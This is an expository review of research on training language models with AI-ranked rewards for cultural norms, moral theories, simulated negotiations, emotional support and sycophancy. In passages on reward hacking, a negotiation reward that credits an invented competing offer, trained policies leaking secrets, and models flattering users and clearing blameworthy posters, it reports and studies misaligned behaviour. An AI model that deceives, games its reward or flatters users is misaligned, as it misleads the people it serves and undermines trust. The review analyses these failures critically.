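Two experiments used a model's rankings to train policies, with very different results. In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained policies on cultural situations, and the policies' advice improved on most tests. In *Training Ethical Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Duarte-Vasquez, Thapa and colleagues (2026) trained policies under five moral theories, and the trained policies answered moral questions about as well as the original model. The ranker in the cultural experiment scored the action that an answer recommended, while the ranker in the moral experiment chose the more convincing argument. This seems to explain much, but not all, of the difference in results.

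### Questions that hide the norm

Yuan and colleagues started from 1,636 norms: 734 from CulturalBench, 725 from NormAd and 177 from FORK, a small set of questions about food customs. A DeepSeek model turned the CulturalBench and FORK questions into one-sentence norms. GPT-5.5 then invented up to three settings for each norm, specifying the time, the place, the relationship between the people and a mistake someone might easily make there.

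Each setting became a short story and a question, neither of which states the norm. For taarof, the story might describe a colleague at a family dinner in Isfahan who declines more rice while glancing at the dish, and the question might ask what the host should do. The policy has to notice that a custom is relevant, as it must with real users' questions, because a host who could state the norm would rarely need to ask.

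Five model agents, all built on GPT-5.5, then checked and repaired the questions:

1. An answering agent, which couldn't see the norm, proposed an action, gave its reasons and guessed the norm.
2. A verifying agent, which could see the norm, made five yes-or-no checks. It asked whether the action was appropriate, whether details in the story supported the guess, whether the guess matched the norm, whether the reasons supported the action, and whether the question gave the norm away.
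3. If only the reasons or the supporting details were weak, an advising agent coached the answering agent for another try.
4. If the question gave the norm away, or the answering agent got the norm or the action wrong, a planning agent and a revising agent rewrote the question.

The loop kept a question once it passed every check and dropped it after five failed rounds. When GPT-5.5 misses a norm, the miss counts as a flaw in the question, so the revising agent adds clues until GPT-5.5 can solve it. As a result, questions about customs that GPT-5.5 knows poorly probably contain stronger hints than a real host would give.

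The loop produced 4,430 questions from 19 cultures, including 624 from China and 217 from Iran. Yuan and colleagues split them by norm, so that no norm in the test set also appeared in training. They then limited the test set to norms from NormAd and called the remaining 222 questions NormCompass, a benchmark. They also had 3,521 questions for training and 449 for validation, for a total of 4,192.

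### One evaluator for the labels and the test

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was given the written norm and scored answers to these questions from 1 to 5. It was instructed to judge only the practical outcome and to ignore writing quality, length and confidence. An answer that breaks the norm gets 1, a vague or mixed answer gets 3, and a fully appropriate one gets 5.

Two people also scored 100 of the answers. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.70 between the two people and 0.73 between people and the model. Evaluators tend to do well when they have a reference. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between native annotators' scores and those of GPT-4o, which compared each answer with a human one. The two people in the CRISP check also worked from the written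 norm, and Yuan and colleagues don't report where the two grew up. The check therefore shows that the model applies a written norm about as people do, but not that Iranians would recognise the norm.

For training data, Yuan and colleagues collected answers from ten models, added answers of deliberately varied quality, and had GPT-5.6 Sol score them all. They formed up to eight preference pairs per question, each made of two answers with different scores. They then trained two reward models on these pairs, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, using the Bradley-Terry loss. The reward models are given the culture, the story, the question and the answer, but not the norm, so they have to rely on what they have learned about it.

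GPT-5.6 Sol therefore both labelled the training data and graded NormCompass. If it tended to overrate answers that sound decisive, the reward model would learn that bias and pass it to the policy, and NormCompass would record the result as better cultural behaviour. This is a form of preference leakage, so tests with other evaluators are more informative.

The most useful of these is *CultureForest* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended questions, each based on three norms from the Cultural Atlas. A small verifier, trained partly on human labels, decides whether an answer satisfies, ignores or violates each norm. For a strict norm, the answer gets 1, −0.5 or −1 points respectively, and for a norm that people may sometimes break, it gets half as many. Final scores range from −100 to 100. Yuan and colleagues used the 1,870 questions from cultures in their training data. CultureForest isn't fully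 independent of CRISP, since the two projects share authors and NormAd, the source of 44% of CRISP's norms, is also based on the Cultural Atlas. But GPT-5.6 Sol isn't used in the scoring.

### Picking the best of several answers

Yuan and colleagues first used their reward models for best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model keeps the one it scores highest. Six small models wrote the answers. For comparison, they also tested seven general reward models, which other developers had trained on broad preference data. The table shows three of these seven.

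| Selector | Parameters | NormCompass, N = 8 | NormCompass, N = 16 | CultureForest, N = 8 | CultureForest, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 3.60 | 3.60 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| CRISP | 0.6 billion | 3.84 | 3.87 | 58.7 | 58.9 |
| CRISP | 4 billion | 3.89 | 3.92 | 59.5 | 60.2 |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 | 4 billion | 3.70 | 3.71 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| QRM Gemma-2 | 27 billion | 3.79 | 3.80 | 56.7 | 56.2 |
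| INF-ORM Llama-3.1 | 70 billion | 3.82 | 3.83 | 56.0 | 55.4 |

On CultureForest, all seven general reward models did worse than random choice, and all seven did worse with 16 answers to choose from than with 8. Having more answers helps a model that scores the right qualities highly, but makes one that scores the wrong qualities highly more likely to pick a bad answer. CRISP's reward models did better with more answers on both benchmarks, although even the better one beat random choice by only about three points on CultureForest.

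In a controlled test, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote three equally fluent answers for each of 100 scenarios: one that followed the norm, one that stayed vague and one that recommended the opposite. Yuan and colleagues kept the 71 sets that GPT-5.6 Sol also scored in that order. General reward models could often tell the appropriate answer from the vague one, but they distinguished it less reliably from the opposite one. In one scenario, a departing employee in Germany receives a present from colleagues, and the norm is to open it in front of them. The general models preferred an answer that recommended thanking everyone warmly and saving the present for later. In the same way, a general reward model might prefer an answer in which the Iranian host politely takes the guest at their word.

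### Training the policy with GRPO

Best-of-N selection leaves the policy unchanged. To change it, Yuan and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a variant of an older algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Any such algorithm has to decide whether an answer did better or worse than expected. PPO trains an extra network to predict the expected reward. GRPO, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, saves the memory for that network by sampling several answers to the same question and comparing each one with the rest of its group. If answer $i$ has reward $R_i$, its advantage in CRISP is

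$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{s + 10^{-6}}$$

where $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $s$ its standard deviation. Suppose four answers to the host earn rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation 0.29, so the advantages are about 1.02, 0.34, 0 and −1.36. Training makes every word of the first answer more likely and every word of the last one less likely, with a limit on how far a single update can go.

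Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate trivial differences between answers. If four good answers had rewards of 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59, their advantages would be 1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22. This small difference would push the policy as hard as the difference between insisting and clearing the table. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) leaves the division out of its training method for this reason.

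In CRISP, each training step used four questions with eight answers each, and 880 steps covered the training set once. Yuan and colleagues first rescaled the reward model's scores to between 0 and 1. An answer in the wrong format received −5, a penalty that can outweigh the cultural signal. If seven valid answers have rewards from 0.2 to 0.9 and the eighth is malformed, even the worst of the seven gets a positive advantage of around 0.2. So early in training, a policy that makes many formatting errors mostly learns to stop making them.

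The researchers trained three policies on four different rewards:

- Skywork is a general reward model of the same size as CRISP's larger one.
- CuSiR is an existing method that the researchers re-created. They prompted Llama-3-8B-Instruct to score each answer for cultural fit, social fit and politeness, and let it see the written norm when scoring cultural fit.
- CRISP is the 4-billion-parameter cultural reward model.
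- CRISP with norm supervision adds a bonus from another model, which reads the norm and the policy's explanation and estimates the probability that the explanation draws on the norm.

| Reward | NormCompass: Qwen3-4B | NormCompass: Qwen3-8B | NormCompass: DeepSeek-R1 7B | CultureForest: Qwen3-4B | CultureForest: Qwen3-8B | CultureForest: DeepSeek-R1 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 3.27 | 3.71 | 2.29 | 56.2 | 60.1 | 39.9 |
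| CuSiR | 3.08 | 3.59 | 2.16 | 24.5 | 26.1 | 21.0 |
| Skywork | 3.52 | 3.60 | 2.77 | 24.0 | 29.4 | 31.9 |
| CRISP | 3.69 | 3.95 | 3.02 | 57.6 | 60.1 | 51.8 |
| CRISP with norm supervision | 3.86 | 4.01 | 3.09 | 60.3 | 58.8 | 53.7 |

CRISP's reward improved every policy on NormCompass. On CultureForest, which deserves more weight, it added 1.4 points for Qwen3-4B, nothing for Qwen3-8B and 11.9 for the DeepSeek model. Part of the DeepSeek gain came from better formatting, because the untrained model had misformatted roughly one answer in seven. The gain was 9.2 points among correctly formatted answers.

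The policies also improved by 4.5 to 7.1 points on CulShield, a yes-or-no test of cultural knowledge. But training on Skywork raised the same scores by 2.8 to 5.9 points, so much of that improvement may not be due to a cultural reward.

The steep losses under Skywork are harder to interpret. Qwen3-4B lost 32 points on CultureForest while its NormCompass score rose. If all three norms behind a question are strict, ignoring one that the answer previously satisfied lowers the score by 50 points, so a 32-point loss is equivalent to about two in three answers each dropping a norm. Formatting errors explain almost none of the loss. The score fell gradually during training, which is consistent with the policy increasingly learning a misplaced preference. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the policy's NormCompass advice higher than before, so its style may also have drifted into something that CultureForest's small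 verifier labels neutral. Human ratings of these CultureForest answers would help settle this, but Yuan and colleagues report none.

CuSiR shows that giving a ranker the cultural norm isn't enough. Its judge had the norm for one of its three scores, but training with that judge made every policy worse on all three benchmarks. A politeness score can work against the cultural score when the custom calls for something that sounds pushy, as it does at an Iranian meal.

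Norm supervision usually raised scores, but not always. With it, Qwen3-8B scored slightly lower on CultureForest than the untrained model. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to formatting errors, and among well-formed answers the supervision raised the score by 0.4 points. Formatting doesn't explain two drops on CulShield, where adding the supervision to CRISP lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 2.3 points and the DeepSeek model's by 3.2, though both stayed above their starting scores.

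Training also had mixed effects within NormCompass. Where the untrained policy's explanation had missed the norm, CRISP raised the average score from 2.29 to 3.17. Where the explanation had already stated the norm clearly, CRISP lowered the average from 4.77 to 4.44, and norm supervision brought it back up to 4.63. Some of that decline is probably chance, because Yuan and colleagues sorted the scenarios by a single answer each. The higher-scoring group therefore contains many lucky first attempts, and a second attempt would score lower on average even without training.

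### Ranking arguments under five moral theories

Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues used the ETHICS dataset, a set of short moral questions with human labels. The questions are divided into five parts: commonsense (whether an action is clearly wrong), justice (whether a reason justifies treating someone differently), deontology (whether an excuse or a claimed duty is reasonable), virtue (whether a character trait fits someone's behaviour), and utilitarianism (which of two situations is more pleasant). The five training sets contain about 96,000 examples in total.

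The researchers first fine-tuned a policy, Flan-T5-XL, on 3,000 labelled examples. They then collected written justifications from Llama-2 and Gemini-1.5-Pro, and used Gemini-1.5-Pro to choose which of two justifications was more persuasive, better suited to the context and closer to the theory. Because Gemini was partly ranking its own writing, it may have favoured its own justifications. In *distilled RLAIF*, these rankings are used to train a small reward model (Pythia-410M) for each theory, and that model's scores guide the policy. In *direct RLAIF*, a prompted language model (GPT-OSS) scores the policy's answers during training, without a separate reward model. Both versions used PPO.

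The first four columns of figures show how often each policy's verdict matched the human label. The last column shows how often the trained reward model scored Gemini's justification above Llama-2's, which is how the researchers tested the reward model.

| Theory | Base model | Supervised training | Distilled RLAIF | Direct RLAIF | Reward model chose Gemini's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 52.0% | 62.7% | 52.3% | 51.3% | 85.7% |
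| Virtue ethics | 55.5% | 78.6% | 56.4% | 56.6% | 28.9% |
| Utilitarianism | 33.3% | 96.9% | 32.2% | 33.6% | 64.1% |
| Deontology | 51.2% | 48.5% | 51.9% | 51.4% | 69.4% |
| Justice | 57.9% | 61.5% | 59.5% | 57.0% | 6.3% |

Supervised training looks far better than either version of RLAIF, but its two largest gains are doubtful. Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues found that the position of the options revealed the answers in the utilitarian part, which probably inflated the 96.9% score. In the virtue part, ETHICS pairs each scenario with five traits, only one of which fits, so a model that always answered "no" would be right about 80% of the time. On the other three parts, supervised training made a clear difference on commonsense morality, a small one on justice and none on deontology.

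### Why the moral policies did not improve

Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues blame a mismatch between the rewards and the policy. Both kinds of reward gave even well-reasoned justifications low scores, between 0 and 0.3 on a scale up to 1. The reward models had been trained on Gemini's writing, and Flan-T5-XL was too weak to match it. On this account, the policy learned to produce generic text in the base model's style because it scored higher than a real attempt, which would be reward hacking. However, their conclusion describes the same feedback as well calibrated.

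Low scores alone shouldn't prevent a model from learning. PPO compares each reward with a predicted reward, so subtracting half a point from every answer's score changes nothing once the prediction has adjusted. If the scores fall in a narrow range, however, the differences between answers might be too small to learn from.

The reward-hacking account also conflicts with the researchers' comparisons. Reward hacking raises the reward, but going back to the base model's style should have lowered it, because the reward models rated the supervised policy's text above the base model's in 69 to 83% of comparisons. They also rated the supervised policy's text above the distilled RLAIF policy's under all five theories, though only barely for virtue and justice, so PPO apparently failed to raise the reward.

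The accuracy figures support the same conclusion, since all ten RLAIF results lie within 1.6 points of the base model. If bad rewards had erased the supervised gains, accuracy would be unlikely to end up so close to the base model's. A training run that hardly changed the base model would produce the same results, and a penalty that pulled the policy back towards the base model might too. The researchers had already tested their pipeline on a summarisation task, which makes a simple programming error less likely but doesn't rule out unsuitable settings for the new task.

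Model size is another possible cause, and Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues suggest a stronger policy as one remedy. But the smallest policy in CRISP was only slightly larger than Flan-T5-XL, with 4 billion parameters against about 3 billion, and a reward model with 0.6 billion beat much larger ones at best-of-N selection. Age may matter more than size, because the newer Qwen3 models had far more training than Flan-T5-XL or Pythia.

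A larger problem is that Gemini's rankings favored persuasive justifications, while the final test counted correct labels, so a well-argued wrong verdict could rank above a poorly argued correct one. In the deontology results, supervised training lowered accuracy by almost three points, yet the reward model scored the supervised model's text above the base model's 83% of the time. Even if PPO had worked perfectly, it might have made the policy's answers more persuasive without making them more accurate.

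The test of the reward models has a related flaw. Every pair contained one text by Gemini and one by Llama-2, so a reward model could pass by recognising which model wrote each text. For justice, the reward model chose Gemini's text only 6% of the time, too far below chance to be noise. Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues explain that the supposedly worse texts for virtue and justice were more detailed, and they report the reversed figures, 71% and 94%, as accuracy. Their explanation may be correct, but it also means that for these two theories the reward models favoured more detailed texts over those the test counted as better.

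CRISP avoided these problems. Its evaluator scored only the recommended action, not the prose, and the final tests also focused on that action. Its pairs mixed answers from ten models with others written to a planned level of quality, so authorship said little about which answer was better. Its norms also settled most questions in advance, more neatly than any moral theory does. The experiments differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that models rank answers about culture better than answers about ethics.

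### Rewarding the argument or the verdict

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, provide a cleaner test of whether rewarding good arguments improves moral judgement. A large model extracted dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and wrote the competing duties as logical statements. A solver program then checked that a character could fulfil either duty but not both. The researchers paired each of the 156 remaining dilemmas with each of five ethical theories, making 780 prompts.

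The policy, a small Gemma-4 model, wrote eight arguments for each prompt and then judged them. It compared all 28 pairs in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. A penalty discouraged long arguments. The untrained model was fairly good at ranking arguments. On a separate set written by people, it gave the same verdict in both orders for about two thirds of the pairs, and on those it agreed with human ratings 78.5% of the time.

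This time the reward clearly changed the policy, which used "must" and "should" much more often and "because" and "though" less often. Its judgement did not improve.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect or hedged | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Policy sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
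| Policy accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Policy picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

A host who writes that the guest is obviously full might get firmer advice from such a policy, but the advice would be at least as likely to rest on the host's mistake. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a policy rewarded for reaching verdicts uses the easiest premise available, the one in the prompt. The model also ranked answers less steadily after training, leaving 47% of the human-written pairs unresolved, up from 34%.

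These results come from one small model, with a single training run for each version of the method. But they strengthen the case that Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues were rewarding the wrong thing, since here the training changed the model without improving its verdicts. They also cast doubt on counting order flips, a common check on rankers, because a policy can halve its flips without judging any better. Putting four worked examples in the prompt cut the flips to 2.1% without any training.

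In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) rewarded the verdict instead. They took 680 dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed and had Claude Sonnet 4 choose between two actions under utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. They then used GRPO to train a separate copy of Qwen3-4B for each theory on 119 dilemmas where the theories diverged. A model earned 3 points for choosing its theory's action, lost 1 for choosing the other and lost 3 for an unclear decision. Using words typical of the theory earned up to 2 more points.

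On 50 new dilemmas, with no theory named in the prompt, the utilitarian policy's alignment score rose from 0.21 to 0.96 and the deontological policy's from 0.21 to 0.66. The virtue policy never exceeded its starting score of 0.59. These scores measure how strongly a policy leans towards one theory relative to the other two, so 0.96 does not mean that the policy chose the utilitarian answer in 96% of the dilemmas. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because An and Du report the best point reached during training and use Claude's labels for both training and testing. Even so, rewarding verdicts in training changed verdicts on new dilemmas. The method teaches a model to choose as Claude thinks a utilitarian would, without establishing whether that is the right way to choose.

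Rubrics offer a compromise between the two kinds of reward. The rubrics in MoReBench, a benchmark of moral reasoning, were written by people and include items on ethical considerations, the interests of those affected and practical recommendations. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026) uses this format for training. Calling GPT-5 for every reward would cost too much, so a 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate GPT-5's verdict on each item and supplied the rewards instead. This kind of reward can reflect the quality of both the reasoning and the recommendation, but the small model also learns to repeat GPT-5's mistakes.

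### Cultural training without a reward model

Some projects on culture skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs. The usual method is Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, whose loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\alpha \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \alpha \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The expression has the Bradley-Terry form, but it replaces each answer's score with how much more likely the policy is than the reference model to write that answer, weighted by the constant $\alpha$. Training on the dinner pair would raise the probability of the insisting answer relative to the accepting one.

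*Pragyaan* (2025) describes a pilot of DPO on cultural data in Indian languages. After training, the 12-billion-parameter Krutrim-2 won or drew against its earlier version in 60.4% of cases and lost in 29.9%. Both versions scored poorly in the remaining 9.7%. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a language model did the scoring and the 60.4% figure combines wins with draws. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) compares DPO with supervised training and with KTO, which splits each pair into one answer marked desirable and one marked undesirable.

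### Preferences from people in seven countries

By contrast, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, trained on people's own preferences. They used the scores that PRISM participants in seven countries had given to answers to test whether a reward model could predict which of two answers a participant preferred. A general reward model was right 58.6% of the time on average, and only 51.6% for Mexico. As in CRISP, a reward model trained on broad preference data had learned little about particular countries.

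Fine-tuning on each country's own pairs raised average accuracy to 62.1%. Oh and colleagues then tried keeping mainly the pairs on which the general model disagreed with the participants, since those should contain what is distinctive about a country. Used alone, this filter lowered accuracy to 46.9%. A model trained only on exceptions apparently learns to reverse mainstream judgements, including the many that people in the country share.

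They corrected for this by giving each pair a weight:

$$W = \min\left(e^{(r_{\text{gen}}(x,y_w) - r_{\text{gen}}(x,y_l))/\beta},\ 1\right)$$

Here $r_{\text{gen}}$ is the general model's score, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the weight falls. With $\beta = 1$, a pair gets a weight of 0.37 if the general model scores the participant's choice one point below the other answer, and 0.05 if it scores it three points below. Accuracy reached 63.4% when the filter and the weights were used together and tuned for the task. The weights reduce the influence of careless ratings and extreme views, but also of a country's preferences where they differ most from the mainstream. A reward model trained this way could learn that Iranian hosts phrase an invitation more formally without learning that they repeat it.

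The 63% accuracy isn't directly comparable with CRISP's close agreement with its human raters, because the tasks differ. Yuan and colleagues gave everyone the same written norm to apply. PRISM's participants had no such norm, and a model that knows only their country can't be right about all of them when people from the same country disagree.

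## Training on judged conversations

Some social tasks, such as making up with an offended guest, take several turns, so a model training for them needs feedback on whole conversations. The result appears only at the end, so a ranker can't properly score the opening line when the model writes it. The model's aims can also conflict, because it can get a concession but damage a friendship, or achieve its goal by lying. Once a ranker has scored the conversation, the developer still has to decide which utterances led to the score, a problem known as credit assignment.

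### Simulated social tasks

Much of this research uses SOTOPIA, a simulated environment that Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built to test social skills. Two language models play characters who have jobs, personalities and secrets. Both know the scene, but each has a private goal. In one scene, a seller is asking $100 for an antique chair on the patio. The seller's goal is to get $90 and the buyer's is to pay $80. The characters take turns to speak, gesture or act until one of them leaves or the conversation reaches 20 turns. SOTOPIA has 40 characters and 90 scenes, 14 of which were difficult for all the tested models and are known as SOTOPIA-hard.

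GPT-4 then scores each character on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | Progress towards the private goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Natural behaviour that fits the character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Learning something new and important |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship or the character's reputation improved |
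| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | Gains and losses |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | Secrets given away |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Norms and laws broken |

The last two dimensions have no positive scores, because Zhou and colleagues treat keeping secrets and following rules as the minimum expected. The overall score is the plain average of all seven, so if a buyer gains three points on the goal by lying and loses three on social rules, the overall score doesn't change.

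*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used the goal score to select training data. GPT-4 played both characters in new scenes, and the researchers fine-tuned the small model Mistral-7B on the performances that GPT-4 had scored highly. The trained model then played both characters itself, and they trained it again on its own highest-scoring performances. On the hard scenes, GPT-4 rated the trained model almost level with itself, at 5.71 against 5.89, while human raters saw a much wider gap, at 4.29 against 5.25. GPT-4 scored both models higher than people did, by 1.4 points for the trained model but only 0.6 for itself.

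### From a conversation's score to an utterance's reward

Selecting whole conversations also means imitating whatever went wrong in the successful ones. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, therefore rewarded utterances separately:

1. GPT-4o plays both characters in 100 scenes, and a model scores each finished conversation.
2. GPT-4o reads the whole conversation and rates how much each of a character's utterances contributed to the result, from 0 for no effect to 3 for a large one.
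3. A reward model learns to predict the resulting rewards from the conversation up to that utterance, since the later replies don't exist yet when the policy is writing.
4. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, first imitates GPT-4o's conversations and then trains with GRPO. At each point in a conversation it writes 16 possible utterances, and the reward model scores them without playing out the rest.

If $G$ is the conversation's score and $A_t$ is the contribution of utterance $t$, rescaled to between 0 and 1, the utterance's reward is

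$$r_t = G \cdot A_t$$

Yu and colleagues calculate this reward separately for the goal, the relationship and knowledge. They rescale each of the three so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, and then average them:

$$R_t = \frac{g_t + c_t + k_t}{3}$$

Here $g_t$, $c_t$ and $k_t$ are the utterance's rescaled rewards for the goal, the relationship and knowledge, weighted equally. If the minimum and maximum used for rescaling come from the same conversation, $G$ cancels out, and the best line of a failed negotiation gets the same reward as the best line of a successful one. If they come from the whole training set, the outcome still affects the reward.

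### A negotiation in four turns

Suppose the policy plays the buyer, speaks four times and gets the chair for $80. GPT-4o gives the conversation 9 out of 10 for the goal. The table compares three ways of rewarding the buyer's utterances. The last column is rescaled within this conversation.

| Buyer's turn and its effect | Same score for every utterance | Goal reward by utterance | Three dimensions combined |
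|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the chair's history and learns that the seller is moving on Friday | 9 | 3 | 0.78 |
| Calls the chair junk and offers $40, which offends the seller | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Invents a shop that sells the same chair for $75, and the seller comes down to $80 | 9 | 9 | 0.33 |
| Pays and thanks the seller | 9 | 0 | 0.11 |

The second column uses assumed contribution ratings of 1, 0, 3 and 0 for the goal. The last column adds ratings of 3, 0, 0 and 1 for the relationship and 3, 0, 0 and 0 for knowledge. With one score for the whole conversation, training encourages the insult as strongly as the friendly question. Rewarding each utterance for its effect on the goal removes the credit for the insult but gives the lie the highest reward. Combining the dimensions gives the question the highest reward, though the reward for the lie is still three times that for the thanks.

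This follows from the method's design. GPT-4o is instructed to rate how much an utterance contributed to the result, regardless of the utterance's quality. A judge would deduct points for lying under the social rules score, but the final reward leaves that score out.

### Ratings from GPT-4o and from people

Yu and colleagues tested these choices on SOTOPIA-hard, with a partner model trained only to imitate GPT-4o. Four annotators also rated some of the conversations without knowing which method had produced them.

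| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Goal score from GPT-4o | Goal score from people |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.76 | – |
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Every utterance gets the conversation's score | 5.61 | – |
| One key utterance gets the whole score | 6.64 | – |
| Utterances divide the score between them | 6.74 | – |
| Separate rating for each utterance, goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Separate rating for each utterance, three dimensions | 7.81 | 5.89 |

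Giving every utterance the same score produced worse results than using no reinforcement learning. The three-dimension version's score fell from 7.81 to 6.69 when GPT-4o had to rate each utterance without seeing what followed. Rewarding the relationship alone produced a goal score of 7.24, slightly higher than rewarding the goal itself, so in these scenes being pleasant often helps a speaker get what they want.

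Human ratings give weaker support for combining dimensions than GPT-4o's ratings do. Combining them raised GPT-4o's ratings by 0.60 points, but raised human ratings by only 0.09, on 28 conversations per method. The gap between GPT-4o's ratings and people's grew from 1.4 points to 1.9, and it had also grown during training in the earlier study. Yu and colleagues argue that the gains don't come from reward hacking, because they held up with five different evaluator models and five different partners. That rules out a quirk of GPT-4o, but language models could still share a bias, possibly toward longer utterances. The trained model's utterances averaged 77 words, compared with 37 after imitation alone, and Yu and colleagues count this increase as a sign of richer contributions.

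Some of the dimensions left out of the reward got worse. On all 90 scenes, the score for keeping secrets fell from −0.09 after imitation to −0.61, and to −1.31 when the goal had double weight. Doubling that weight also lowered the goal score, from 8.57 to 8.12. The drop in secrecy is small on a ten-point scale, but such side effects can be expected when a reward covers only some of the competing aims.

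Later projects divide the credit differently. *SAVOIR* (2026) uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that credits each contributor with its average effect across different combinations of contributors. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) goes back to a single judgement by GPT-5 at the end of the conversation, with a decay factor of 0.9 per turn. *SocialRL* (2026) scores every turn against a rubric whose weights depend on the stage of the conversation, so keeping the relationship can count more at one stage and reaching the goal can count more at another.

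### Rewarding a simulated user's mood

A chat model that comforts someone has to serve the other person, whereas the policy in the negotiation had a goal of its own. A developer might simply reward the chat model for making that person feel better. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), from Tencent, did this with simulated users. Each user is a language model with a persona, a problem, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, it updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 and writes down the thoughts behind the change. The conversation lasts at most ten turns, and the reward is the final emotion score divided by 100.

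Training with PPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on a benchmark of such conversations from 13.3 to 79.2, close to GPT-4o's 79.9. The share of conversations that ended with a very unhappy user fell from 76% to 9%. Scores on mathematics and coding hardly changed. DeepSeek-V3 simulated the users in both training and testing, so preference leakage may have inflated the result. The score on everyday chat, which the training didn't cover, rose less, from 37.8 to 62.1.

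Wang and colleagues call the emotion score verifiable, meaning that the simulated user derives it through explicit, repeatable steps. This doesn't establish that a real person would feel the same, or that feeling better was the right outcome. During training, the policy used much more praise and empathy, categories that include praising the user's actions and agreeing with the user's view. Advice remained rare. The researchers interpret the shift as genuine empathy replacing shallow solutions, and the advice the policy did give became more welcome. But if a host who has humiliated a guest wants comfort, the guest's feelings can't affect the reward because the guest isn't in the conversation.

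Wang and colleagues also trained against a more reserved simulated user, which accepted 33% of the model's approaches instead of 52%, but this didn't solve the problem. The resulting policy scored 66.4 and did worse than the original even in conversations with reserved users. A later method, from *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), generates a new rubric for each turn and improves on RLVER's results. The paper warns that such a reward can make a model more persuasive as well as more supportive, and recommends monitoring for manipulation and over-reliance.

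### Siding with the person who asks

These rewards can encourage sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. The attribution instructions in SOTOPIA-RL already tend to favor it, because they define an effective utterance as one that draws a positive response from the other character. Older tests of sycophancy checked whether a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. They don't work for personal advice, because there is often no agreed correct answer.

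*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ELEPHANT, a test based on the sociological idea of face, the self-image a person wants to keep up in company. The test counts an answer as sycophantic when it protects the user's face more than it should. The paper compares answers written by people with answers from eight models on 3,027 open-ended questions, mostly about relationships and personal troubles. GPT-4o labelled the answers.

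| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Comforts the user without criticism | 76% | 22% |
| Hedges or suggests instead of advising plainly | 87% | 20% |
| Recommends only coping or reflection | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 90% | 60% |

For moral judgements, Cheng and colleagues used 4,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The top comment blamed the poster in half of them. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree. The top comment blamed them, while GPT-4o praised their intention to clean up. On average, the models cleared 42% of the posters whom the top comment had blamed.

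The forum's verdicts are a rough standard because a single top comment can hide a divided vote, and the commenters are strangers who have heard only one side. Models can also err by blaming innocent authors. When asked for a bare verdict, Gemini 1.5 Flash cleared only 18% of the authors the forum had blamed, but it blamed 47% of those the forum had cleared. Prompting for direct, even critical advice made the other models harsher too. With the best prompt for each model, the average share of wrongdoers cleared fell from 44% to 27%, but the share of innocent authors blamed rose from 25% to 42%, so the models were no more accurate.

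Newer studies have similar results, though they differ on what counts as sycophancy. The Decoder reports that in a 2026 study by Cheng and others, published in *Science*, people endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time, and eleven models did so 38 to 55 percentage points more often. *FIGS* (2026) objects that ELEPHANT counts warmth itself as sycophancy. Replies written to be as cold as possible passed ELEPHANT, but most failed a separate check for whether they gave the user the validation the situation deserved. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that theories of face draw on Western, individualistic models of interaction. An Iranian adviser who hedges out of courtesy would therefore score as sycophantic.

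### Where the agreement comes from

If people prefer flattering answers, preference data will reflect that. Cheng and colleagues checked 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets, with two thirds of the requests coming from PRISM. The preferred answers contained significantly more comfort and hedging than the rejected ones, but they didn't accept the user's framing or avoid suggesting practical action any more often. The researchers didn't test whether the preferred answers sided more often with users who were in the wrong, so the finding concerns tone more than moral judgement.

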